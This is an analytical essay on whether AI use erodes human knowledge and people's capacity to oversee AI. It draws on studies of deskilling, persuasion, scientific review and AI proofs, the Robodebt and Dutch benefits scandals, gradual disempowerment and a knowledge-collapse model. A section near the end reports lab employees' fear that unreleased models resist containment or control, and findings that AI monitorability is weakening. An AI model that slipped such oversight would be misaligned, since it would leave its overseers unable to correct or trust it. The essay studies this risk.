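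The most relevant skill for governing AI is finding its mistakes. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 people each wrote one short program by hand and another with AI. The researchers then planted errors in both. Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in the code they had written by hand and 80 per cent in the code they had written with AI, so they missed errors nearly twice as often in the AI-assisted code. In code they had never seen, they found 67 per cent.

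AI cut the writing time by ten minutes, and searching the AI-assisted code took only half a minute longer. That trade-off is well worth making for a short program in which a missed error does little harm, but not for a payments system. Participants understood the AI-assisted code less well, yet they did not test it more thoroughly to compensate. Ten admitted to checking it only superficially, including one who said "tests pass, zap, done". The programs were far smaller than those companies run, and several participants expected the gap to widen with size.

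*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is the most famous study in this field and one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or alone while sensors recorded their brain activity. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from their own essays. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which the ChatGPT users and those who had written alone swapped conditions.

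In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the study's design needed about 159 participants. They also find that the results and discussion contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the last session. Search-engine users could quote their essays as well as people who wrote unaided, which counts against the idea that every kind of outside help builds up a mental debt. People who wrote little of an essay will struggle to quote from it, so that difficulty is little evidence about their brains. The study justifies running a larger one, but it doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT causes lasting damage.

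### What happened to mathematics students

Short experiments cannot show whether small losses add up over years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to find out. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that several million students use each year. Some ALEKS exercises are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds. Others require the student to read and move parts of a graph on the screen, which makes them much harder to give to a chatbot.

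After ChatGPT appeared, college students began to spend less time on the word problems relative to the graph problems, and by late 2025 the drop was 27 per cent. It was 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students, and there was no drop among ten-year-olds. In placement tests, students sped up in the same way when they worked unsupervised, but not when someone was watching.

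Students also seem to have learnt less. On randomly chosen questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would reduce a student's chance of answering correctly from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, since the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent.

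Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, and four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which sells the platform. But it is hard to think of another cause that would affect word problems but not graphs, affect teenagers but not ten-year-olds, and have no effect under supervision. In a randomised trial that supports the same conclusion, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave roughly 1,000 high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48 per cent, but they did 17 per cent worse than other students in an exam taken without GPT-4. A version designed to guide students through a problem did less harm.

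### Where AI teaches people

In some jobs, people learn from AI while they use it. The customer-support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond kept some of their improvement during outages, when they had to answer customers without the AI assistant. The least experienced agents gained most from the assistant. It suggested replies modelled on those of the best agents, so novices saw hundreds of good examples while still deciding what to send.

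Professional Go players have improved too. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play had barely changed for decades, then rose after the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Players studied the machine's moves and began trying new ones of their own. However, they had a strong reason to learn because they must play in tournaments without AI, whereas an official who will always have an AI system available has no such reason.

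The timing of AI use may matter as much as motivation. Pillay describes an experiment in which researchers in Chicago and Toronto asked people to write a critical argument from documents. When people had enough time, consulting AI at the start made their work worse, partly because they settled on its framing of the problem. Consulting it after they had thought for themselves led them to engage more deeply with opposing views. If a school or ministry could get people to wait before asking AI for help, it could therefore keep much of the benefit.

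### Has public knowledge shrunk or moved?

A society can lose shared knowledge even if its members stay as capable as before, because they may stop putting what they know where others can find it. The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, including Chinese and Russian ones. Experienced users cut back as much as new ones, and the average quality of posts did not change, which suggests that the decline was not limited to repetitive beginners' questions.

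Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning less, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents that researchers cannot see. Counting posts on a single website cannot show which is happening. Researchers would need to follow the same programmers across public sites, internal documents and chats, and check whether useful solutions still reach people outside the firm.

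Moving questions from public sites to private AI chats would be a loss for shared knowledge even if people reasoned as much as before. Strangers can correct a public answer or find it ten years later, but they can't do either with a private chat. An AI company might train its next model on the chat, so the solution could still help other people, but they would depend on the company for it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model whether this loss eventually makes the AI worse too.

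The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent from the same months of 2024. It attributed this to AI search summaries and to young people looking for information on social media. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a Wikipedia article may learn as much as someone who reads the article itself. The danger is that fewer visitors will eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors, but the fall in page views does not show that this has happened.

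### More papers than people can check

Scientists have adopted AI quickly. Kobak and colleagues (2025) measured this in 15 million biomedical abstracts by looking for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves". They estimated that scientists had used AI on at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts published in 2024, and the figure is probably much higher now. This needn't be a bad thing, since a Brazilian biologist who gets help with English can spend more time on biology.

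AI makes papers easier to write but doesn't make it equally easy to find qualified people to check them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Its moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which still allows one person to submit 24 thin papers a year. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, published by arXiv, describes the limit as a stopgap. Submissions rose again that month, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

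Reviewers also use AI. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that AI had written or heavily altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that tired reviewers used AI to save time. A good AI reviewer might catch errors that a tired person misses. But if a paper's author and reviewer rely on similar models, they may miss the same errors.

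The number of submissions shows that reviewers are under strain, but none of these figures measures how much reviewers now miss or whether published science has become less reliable. To find out, a journal could plant errors in manuscripts each year and record how many its reviewers caught.

### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

Yang and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Kellin Pelrine, argue that three mechanisms of epistemic decline are likely to reinforce one another: persuasion, cognitive offloading (letting AI do one's thinking) and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to persuade of a false one, and may then publish it where it becomes training data for the next model.

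*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert persuasion seems much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation that openly tried to persuade people.

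These results make secret mass manipulation look less likely than many people feared, at least on economic policy. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election, but someone would have to control a chatbot that much of the electorate used. Open persuasion is the more serious possibility, but it requires people to sit through an argument, which most voters avoid.

Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true. But in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI more persuasive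 also tended to make it less accurate. The effect of persuasive AI on public knowledge will therefore depend a lot on what the companies and governments running it want people to believe.

The trials of programmers and students support the second mechanism, offloading, for skills, but there is less evidence that people offload beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines the fullest form of belief offloading as adopting a belief because of what an AI system said, acting on it, and continuing to hold it afterwards. People have always taken beliefs from newspapers, priests and friends, but hundreds of millions now consult a handful of models, so one update could push many of them in the same direction at once. When people misjudge a policy for different reasons, their mistakes partly cancel out, but a mistake they all got from the same model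 does not. The paper is conceptual and did not test how often belief offloading happens.

The usual evidence for feedback loops is an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained AI models repeatedly on their own output. The models gradually lost the rarer material and degenerated. Kallel and El Louadi consider this a useful analogy but not evidence about people, and AI companies have kept improving their models even as AI text spread across the internet. In a study closer to the human problem, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that short stories were judged better when writers could use ideas from AI, but that the stories also resembled one another more. That may matter little for short stories, but if scientists all pursued the same few hypotheses, they could miss the right one.

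### Does a proof that few people understand count as knowledge?

The strongest evidence against decline comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar reward. That month OpenAI also published a faster way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers behind much of computing, and in November it published a proof that no method can take fundamentally fewer steps. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the two results together put the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. In December one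 of OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

Very few people can follow these proofs, as was already true of some proofs that mathematicians completed without AI. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that hardly anyone has read in full. Other mathematicians use the theorem because they trust the people who checked it. For several of the new results, they can trust Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Somebody must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

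An AI proof adds a result that people can rely on, but it adds to what people can do only after further work. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Other computer scientists could then learn the method and build on it. Outside researchers have likewise re-proved OpenAI's faster way of multiplying matrices.

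Mathematical results may soon arrive faster than people can understand them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that an AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs would have been among the top results of 2025, yet Aaronson had almost forgotten it within days of its appearance. If that becomes normal, the number of theorems could grow while the share that anybody understands shrinks. Mathematics would still contain more knowledge than before, but mathematicians would rely more on AI to identify the theorems worth reading.

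Some discoveries need hardly any such work. AFP reported that people used AI in 2026 to solve dozens of historical ciphers, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The engineer Carter Church decoded the letter in six hours, and historians can now read it for themselves.

Forecasting falls between the two. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. Anyone can check a forecast after the event, so people can learn whether to trust the system even if they can't follow its reasoning. But a government that receives only a number, without the reasoning behind it,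 will not know what to change if it dislikes the forecast.

Mathematics and forecasting are unusually favourable cases, because a program can check a proof and people can compare a forecast with what happened. The invented country's ministry has no comparable way to check whether a refused claimant deserved the benefit. To judge that, officials have to understand the rules and the claimant's circumstances, and AI's success in proving theorems doesn't show that officials still understand either.

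### How far is this from collapse?

The production of reliable knowledge is rising, at least in mathematics and computing. Scientists are struggling to check new work, and people are contributing less to at least one important public archive, but nobody has shown that either problem is widespread or permanent. The best large-scale estimate of lost learning is equivalent to a few extra wrong answers on a mathematics test. A loss of that size is worrying across a generation of students, but it is far from a collapse.

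This is not much comfort, for two reasons. First, most of the experiments tested assistants that people had to question one step at a time. Current systems can complete the whole task, which leaves even less for a learner to do, and Shen and Tamkin expected this to increase the loss of learning. Second, skills take a long time to disappear from a workforce. A student who began pasting word problems into ChatGPT at 16, in early 2023, is 19 or 20 now and will not be the senior engineer responsible for a power grid until about 2045. Until then, most people in such jobs will have learnt them without AI.

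## Are people losing the capacity to govern the AI systems they depend on?

People have lost the ability to correct automated government systems before, and took years to regain it. Benefits agencies in Australia and the Netherlands demanded money from huge numbers of people who did not owe it, and continued after their own lawyers warned them. Both countries eventually stopped. Whether people could correct AI that ran most of an economy is still mainly a matter of argument, although staff at two leading AI companies fear that they cannot control their newest models.

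### Five abilities

The capacity to govern AI consists of five abilities. Suppose a benefits office decides a million claims a year. Before AI, it took six weeks to decide each claim and got 6 per cent wrong. With AI, it takes two days and gets 3 per cent wrong. The service has improved by any usual measure, but the office could still have lost all five abilities.

*Understanding* means that someone can say why the office refused a claim. Software can attach a reason to every refusal without giving anyone this ability. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes an agency that sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach knows why the rule is the way it is.

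*Noticing errors* gets harder when the errors follow a pattern that nobody is looking for. Tired caseworkers make scattered mistakes, but software may wrongly refuse every claimant who has two part-time jobs. If these claimants make 1 per cent of claims, a reviewer who checks a sample of 100 decisions each week will see about one such refusal, and it will look like an isolated mistake.

Correcting mistakes matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the old office made 60,000 mistakes a year and corrected two-thirds of them after complaints, leaving 20,000 people without money they were owed. If the new office makes half as many mistakes but corrects only one in six, 25,000 people go without money they are owed.

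*Overriding* means that a caseworker can pay a claimant today regardless of what the software recommends. The office may formally keep this power but give caseworkers good reason not to use it. A caseworker who always agrees with the software will be right 97 per cent of the time, while one who overrides it will have to explain why.

The ability to work without the system is the one least likely to show up in service figures, because the office never uses it in a good year. The firms Rohde describes find out what they have lost only when something breaks and they need people who know how the system came to work as it does.

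Yao calls the loss of such abilities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from deskilling, because an agency's specialists could stay highly skilled while the people it serves had no usable way to challenge its decisions. Yao argues that even if an AI carried out every task perfectly once someone had set its goal, people would still have to decide whether the goal was right and who should answer for the result. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this kind of loss occurs. It is strongest for the abilities to correct and override AI. It is weaker for noticing errors, since an AI that made none would leave people with fewer to notice, though a badly chosen goal can do as much harm as a mistake.

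### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme ran on fixed rules and involved no AI, but it is one of the clearest examples of how automation can exceed people's ability to challenge it. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what went wrong.

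For years, officials had compared the income people declared to the benefits agency with what their employers declared to the tax office. Staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the agency sent 20,000 notices a week and left the recipients to prove they owed nothing. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

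If a recipient did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. For example, someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would spread the year's income of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, making it appear that the person had failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits. Australian law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so this person owed nothing.

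Recipients had little chance of working this out, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. The designers also left the compliance team's telephone number off the first letters to push people online, although pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017 the agency had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* recounts that staff could do little to help, because the software followed rules that allowed no exceptions. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

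People outside the agency nevertheless noticed the errors within months. By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

Outside review failed to correct the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, officials first supplied newer advice that supported averaging, then explained away the 2014 warning with a false account of how the scheme had changed. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers used it to answer critics. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts, ruling that averaging could not prove them. The agency dealt with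 those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. Because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, other recipients could not easily rely on them.

The government changed its position only after two court challenges. The first claimant, Masterton, sued in February 2019. The agency cancelled the debt that May, which ended the case before a judge could rule. A University of Sydney commentary (2023) describes this tactic as gaming the challenge. The agency also cancelled the debt in the second case, Amato, but that case continued. By then the government's most senior legal adviser had told it that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped claiming debts on that basis, and the Federal Court declared that such averages were not enough.

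The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. Compensation has taken much longer. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily (2026). People who ask for an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the package was supposed to save.

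Robodebt is weak evidence that technology by itself makes people helpless. Anyone with the payslips could check the sums, and the Commission blamed dishonest officials and ministers seeking savings. But the case shows that understanding a system and noticing its errors can do little to stop it. Critics could do both by early 2017, yet the government took almost three more years to give way. If an AI model had produced the debts by a method nobody could check by hand, the critics would have lacked their best argument.

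The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, published rules and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The Commission thought that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government in power.

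### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. It read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who received €10,000 in a year and could not document €200 of the costs might have to repay the full €10,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

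From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. Officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores, so they were in much the same position as the staff of the invented country's ministry.

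As in Australia, the warnings came early. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but senior officials set her memo aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, and its judges later admitted they had kept to it for too long.

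Journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents' lawyers exposed the facts. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published the report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 victims, at a cost of billions of euros. Elections contributed little to this outcome. The prime minister's party came first again two months after the resignation, and most voters had never received one of the demands.

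A harsh law and the officials who applied it did more damage than the model, which only helped choose whom to check. But the model led to more checks on people who already had trouble defending themselves, and its output included no reasons that officials could question.

Neither agency corrected itself until people outside its control put pressure on it. They could succeed because there were still independent courts, a free press and staff who could rework the files by hand. Correction also took a long time because the victims had little leverage, since a government can survive the anger of benefit claimants much more easily than a strike by its tax inspectors.

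### Why the loss might spread

Kulveit and colleagues in effect ask what would happen if most people had as little leverage as those claimants. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
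3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system speeds up the loss in the others.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to protect even their basic needs.

This can happen even if AI systems obey people. Firms currently need people as workers and as customers, whose spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP. If AI does the work, wages stop reaching households, and firms have less reason to produce what households want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to a faster rival that has dropped it. When people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

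States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can write a memo like Palmen's. An automated army or tax office would have fewer people who could do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state automated in this way to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the people whose support they need.

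The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread widely even if it ruined its followers.

Trying to fix one system can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, households have money again, but they depend on a state that does not need them. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made media to protect the public gains power over what the public hears.

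Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people lose their say in a thriving economy. This loss would not show up as poverty. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The second step matters because voting and the law might keep governments accountable even if they didn't depend on people's labour. The closest test is research on oil states, and its findings are mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway had a strong parliament and civil service before it found oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large new source of income.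 But Norway still needs its citizens as teachers, police officers and soldiers, and AI could eventually reduce that need too.

The first step is also open to dispute. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the rich and organised interests. If that is right, citizens have less influence for AI to take away, and they are less able to defend it. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. When they disagreed, each side won about half the time. So average citizens probably start with more influence than Gilens and Page's result implies.

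### Would ordinary institutions prevent it?

AI systems cannot own property or vote, so their owners and elected governments would keep legal control of them. Pensioners supply little labour and no military service, yet politicians in rich democracies take great care not to offend them. If votes can protect pensioners, they might also protect everyone else once AI does most work.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legal rights would be enough to preserve people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political power and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. Owning assets does not guarantee influence when the economy is changing quickly. Voters could likewise keep every formal right while their representatives relied on AI to tell them what existing laws mean and what to put in new ones.

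The aristocracy is a somewhat reassuring example, because many of its families stayed comfortable for generations and the people who took power from it later had to share that power more widely. Pensioners are protected too, but this may be partly because they have working relatives and worked for years themselves. Both examples are weak evidence, since nobody has seen a democracy in which most adults were economically unnecessary.

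AI that reliably does what its users want could also strengthen oversight. Someone who received a Robodebt notice could probably have used one of today's AI assistants to find the averaging error in minutes and draft an appeal. If 100,000 people had done so, the agency could not have settled the appeals quietly one at a time. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest using AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

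They reply that every AI system could follow its instructions while the overall result moved away from what people want. The claimant's assistant would look for reasons to pay, and the agency's system would look for savings, as its minister had asked. Better tools would help claimants understand decisions and notice errors, but they would not have made the Australian agency obey rulings it already had and chose to ignore. That requires courts and officials with the power to enforce a decision. Someone must also be able to tell when the AI tools themselves are wrong.

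In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) instead expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier technologies did while firms reorganised around them. Factories took about 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric power. Regulation and the consequences of failure slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, so institutions would have time to adapt. The two researchers also expect specifying, monitoring and controlling AI to become a large part of many jobs. If so, people's capacity to govern AI would grow as it spread.

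Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about gradual change, so slow adoption does not refute it. Slow adoption gives people time, but they could become more dependent during that time. Governments also sometimes move quickly. The Australian minister approved work on Robodebt in February 2015, and the government adopted it in that May's budget. In September 2016 the agency went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, without having properly evaluated its pilots. Agencies seem most likely to abandon caution when they expect savings and their mistakes affect people who cannot switch to another provider.

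Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about jobs is easier to check. If they are right, organisations that adopt AI should be hiring and training people to supervise it, and those people should be getting better at finding its mistakes. If these organisations instead cut their senior staff and reviewers, even slowly, Kulveit and colleagues' account would become more plausible.

### Can the companies control their own models?

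Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that anyone can safely release the models they are testing internally (Mills, 2026), even though the companies that build AI should be better placed than anyone to oversee it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

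OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. Employees said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

The two dozen anonymous sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources know more about these models than outsiders do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

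Some of the most impressive gains come from the same unreleased models. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. It may therefore be hard to get such discoveries from frontier models without also facing the problem of controlling them. The companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would reduce some dangers but leave fewer outsiders able to examine the models.

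A benefits office could use a weaker, better understood model instead of the most capable one and still get most of the improvement in speed and accuracy that its claimants care about. The difficulties at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strong reason to worry about the most capable systems, but they do not show that governments have already lost control of the ordinary AI in their offices.

### Delegation and dependence

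People can rely on others and still keep control. A patient who trusts a surgeon can ask for a second opinion or refuse the operation. Citizens leave lawmaking to their representatives, but, as Yao points out, they keep some control as long as they can criticise, organise against and replace them. This kind of delegation is voluntary, and people can end it without undue hardship.

Using an AI system becomes dependence when people cannot opt out. Yao does not count an opt-out as real if anyone who uses it faces delays, worse service or suspicion. It also matters who chose the system. A ministry may adopt one freely, but its claimants cannot go to another ministry.

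The Australian government could end Robodebt's averaging with an announcement because the scheme only collected debts. Pensions and unemployment benefits went out as usual the next day. If a government switched off a system that calculated and paid those benefits, millions of people would be left without money unless it had another way to pay them. That system would be far harder to abandon than Robodebt, even if the two were equally inaccurate and equally hard to understand.

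The time an agency would need before it could work without AI is a rough measure of its dependence. Suppose the office with a million claims needs 1,000 experienced caseworkers to operate without AI. Training takes two years, and each experienced caseworker can train three others at once. If 120 remain, the office will have 480 after two years and 1,920 after four, provided nobody leaves. If only 12 remain, it will need eight years to reach 1,000.

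This is more hopeful than the claim that lost capacity never returns. Cutting the number of experts by a factor of ten only doubles the recovery time, so even a small group is worth keeping. But claimants cannot wait four years for their money, so in the meantime the office would have to keep using a system it had decided not to trust.

The calculation also assumes that only this office has lost its experts. An agency in that position can borrow experts from another agency or hire them back from private firms. But if every agency and firm has made the same choice, there are none to borrow or hire. Each decision could have been reversible on its own, but the country would be unable to reverse them all within a useful time.

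## Can better AI advice leave everyone worse off in the long run?

In theory it can. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model in which AI advice improves each decision at the time but can leave later generations worse off than if AI had never existed. People who learn less for themselves also add less to what everyone knows, so the harm can arise even though nobody in the model misjudges their own interests. The size of the harm depends mainly on how readily people give up learning and how much general knowledge AI adds by itself, and nobody has measured either.

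A hospital shows how this could happen. To treat an infection, a doctor needs to know which bacterium the patient has and which antibiotics still work against it. Testing a sample in the laboratory identifies the bacterium and adds a result to the table of drug resistance that all the hospital's doctors use. If an AI system can identify the bacterium from the patient's symptoms and records, the doctor has less reason to send a sample, and the patient gets treatment sooner. But bacteria keep evolving, and with fewer samples the table slowly goes out of date. Eventually doctors can identify each patient's infection but no longer know which antibiotics will cure it.

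In the model, the resistance table is general knowledge and the patient's bacterium is context-specific knowledge.

### How the model works

In each period, a new cohort of people makes one decision each. Everyone estimates two things, the general state of the world and the facts of their own case, and an estimate is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. At a precision of 4, for example, the typical error is half a unit. The chance that an estimate with precision *x* is right is

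G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 68 per cent at a precision of 1, 84 per cent at 2 and 95 per cent at 4, so each extra unit of precision helps less than the one before.

A person's expected payoff is

aG(X) + bG(X)G(Y) − e^α/α.

Here X is the precision of the general knowledge the cohort inherits, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case. The number *a* is the value of getting only the general part right, *b* is the extra value of getting both parts right, and the two add up to 1. Knowing your own case is worth nothing without general knowledge, an assumption that matters a great deal later. The last term is the burden of the person's effort, *e*, and the exponent α, which is greater than 1, sets how quickly that burden grows with effort.

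Knowledge of one's own case comes from three sources:

Y = p + he + τ.

People start with some knowledge, *p*. Effort adds to it at a rate *h*, and AI advice adds its own precision, τ. People then choose the effort at which a little more would cost exactly as much as it gains them:

bhG(X)g(Y) = e^(α−1),

where *g* is the slope of G. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, since identifying a bacterium is more useful to a doctor who knows which drugs kill it. AI advice makes effort less worthwhile because the doctor already has a good idea of the answer. The benefit to other people appears nowhere in this condition. Each person's contribution to the common stock is too small to affect their own decisions, so they ignore it, which makes it an externality.

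The stock of general knowledge in the next period, X′, is

X′ = 1/(S + 1/(X + kIe)).

Here *k* is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, *I* is the size of the community that pools what it learns, and *S* is the variance of the change in the world between periods. The community adds its contributions, kIe, to the stock it inherited, and then the world changes and makes part of the total obsolete. However much people learn, they cannot pass on a stock larger than 1/S. AI precision does not appear in this equation, so AI can damage general knowledge only by reducing effort.

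### A worked example

Suppose a decision succeeds only if both parts are right, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Let α be 2, *h*, *k* and *p* all be 1, *S* be 0.1 and the community size be 10. These numbers are for illustration, and nobody has estimated them from data.

Without AI, each person chooses an effort of 0.19, so the community adds 1.9 to an inherited stock of 3.5, making 5.4. The change in the world then reduces this to 1/(0.1 + 1/5.4), or 3.5 again, so the stock stays at that level as long as nothing else changes. The table compares this outcome with the long-run results under two AI systems.

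| | No AI | AI precision 2 | AI precision 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per person | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Stock of general knowledge | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting the general part right | 94% | 82% | 51% |
| Chance of getting one's own case right | 72% | 92% | 99% |
| Chance of getting both right | 68% | 76% | 50% |
| Long-run payoff | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

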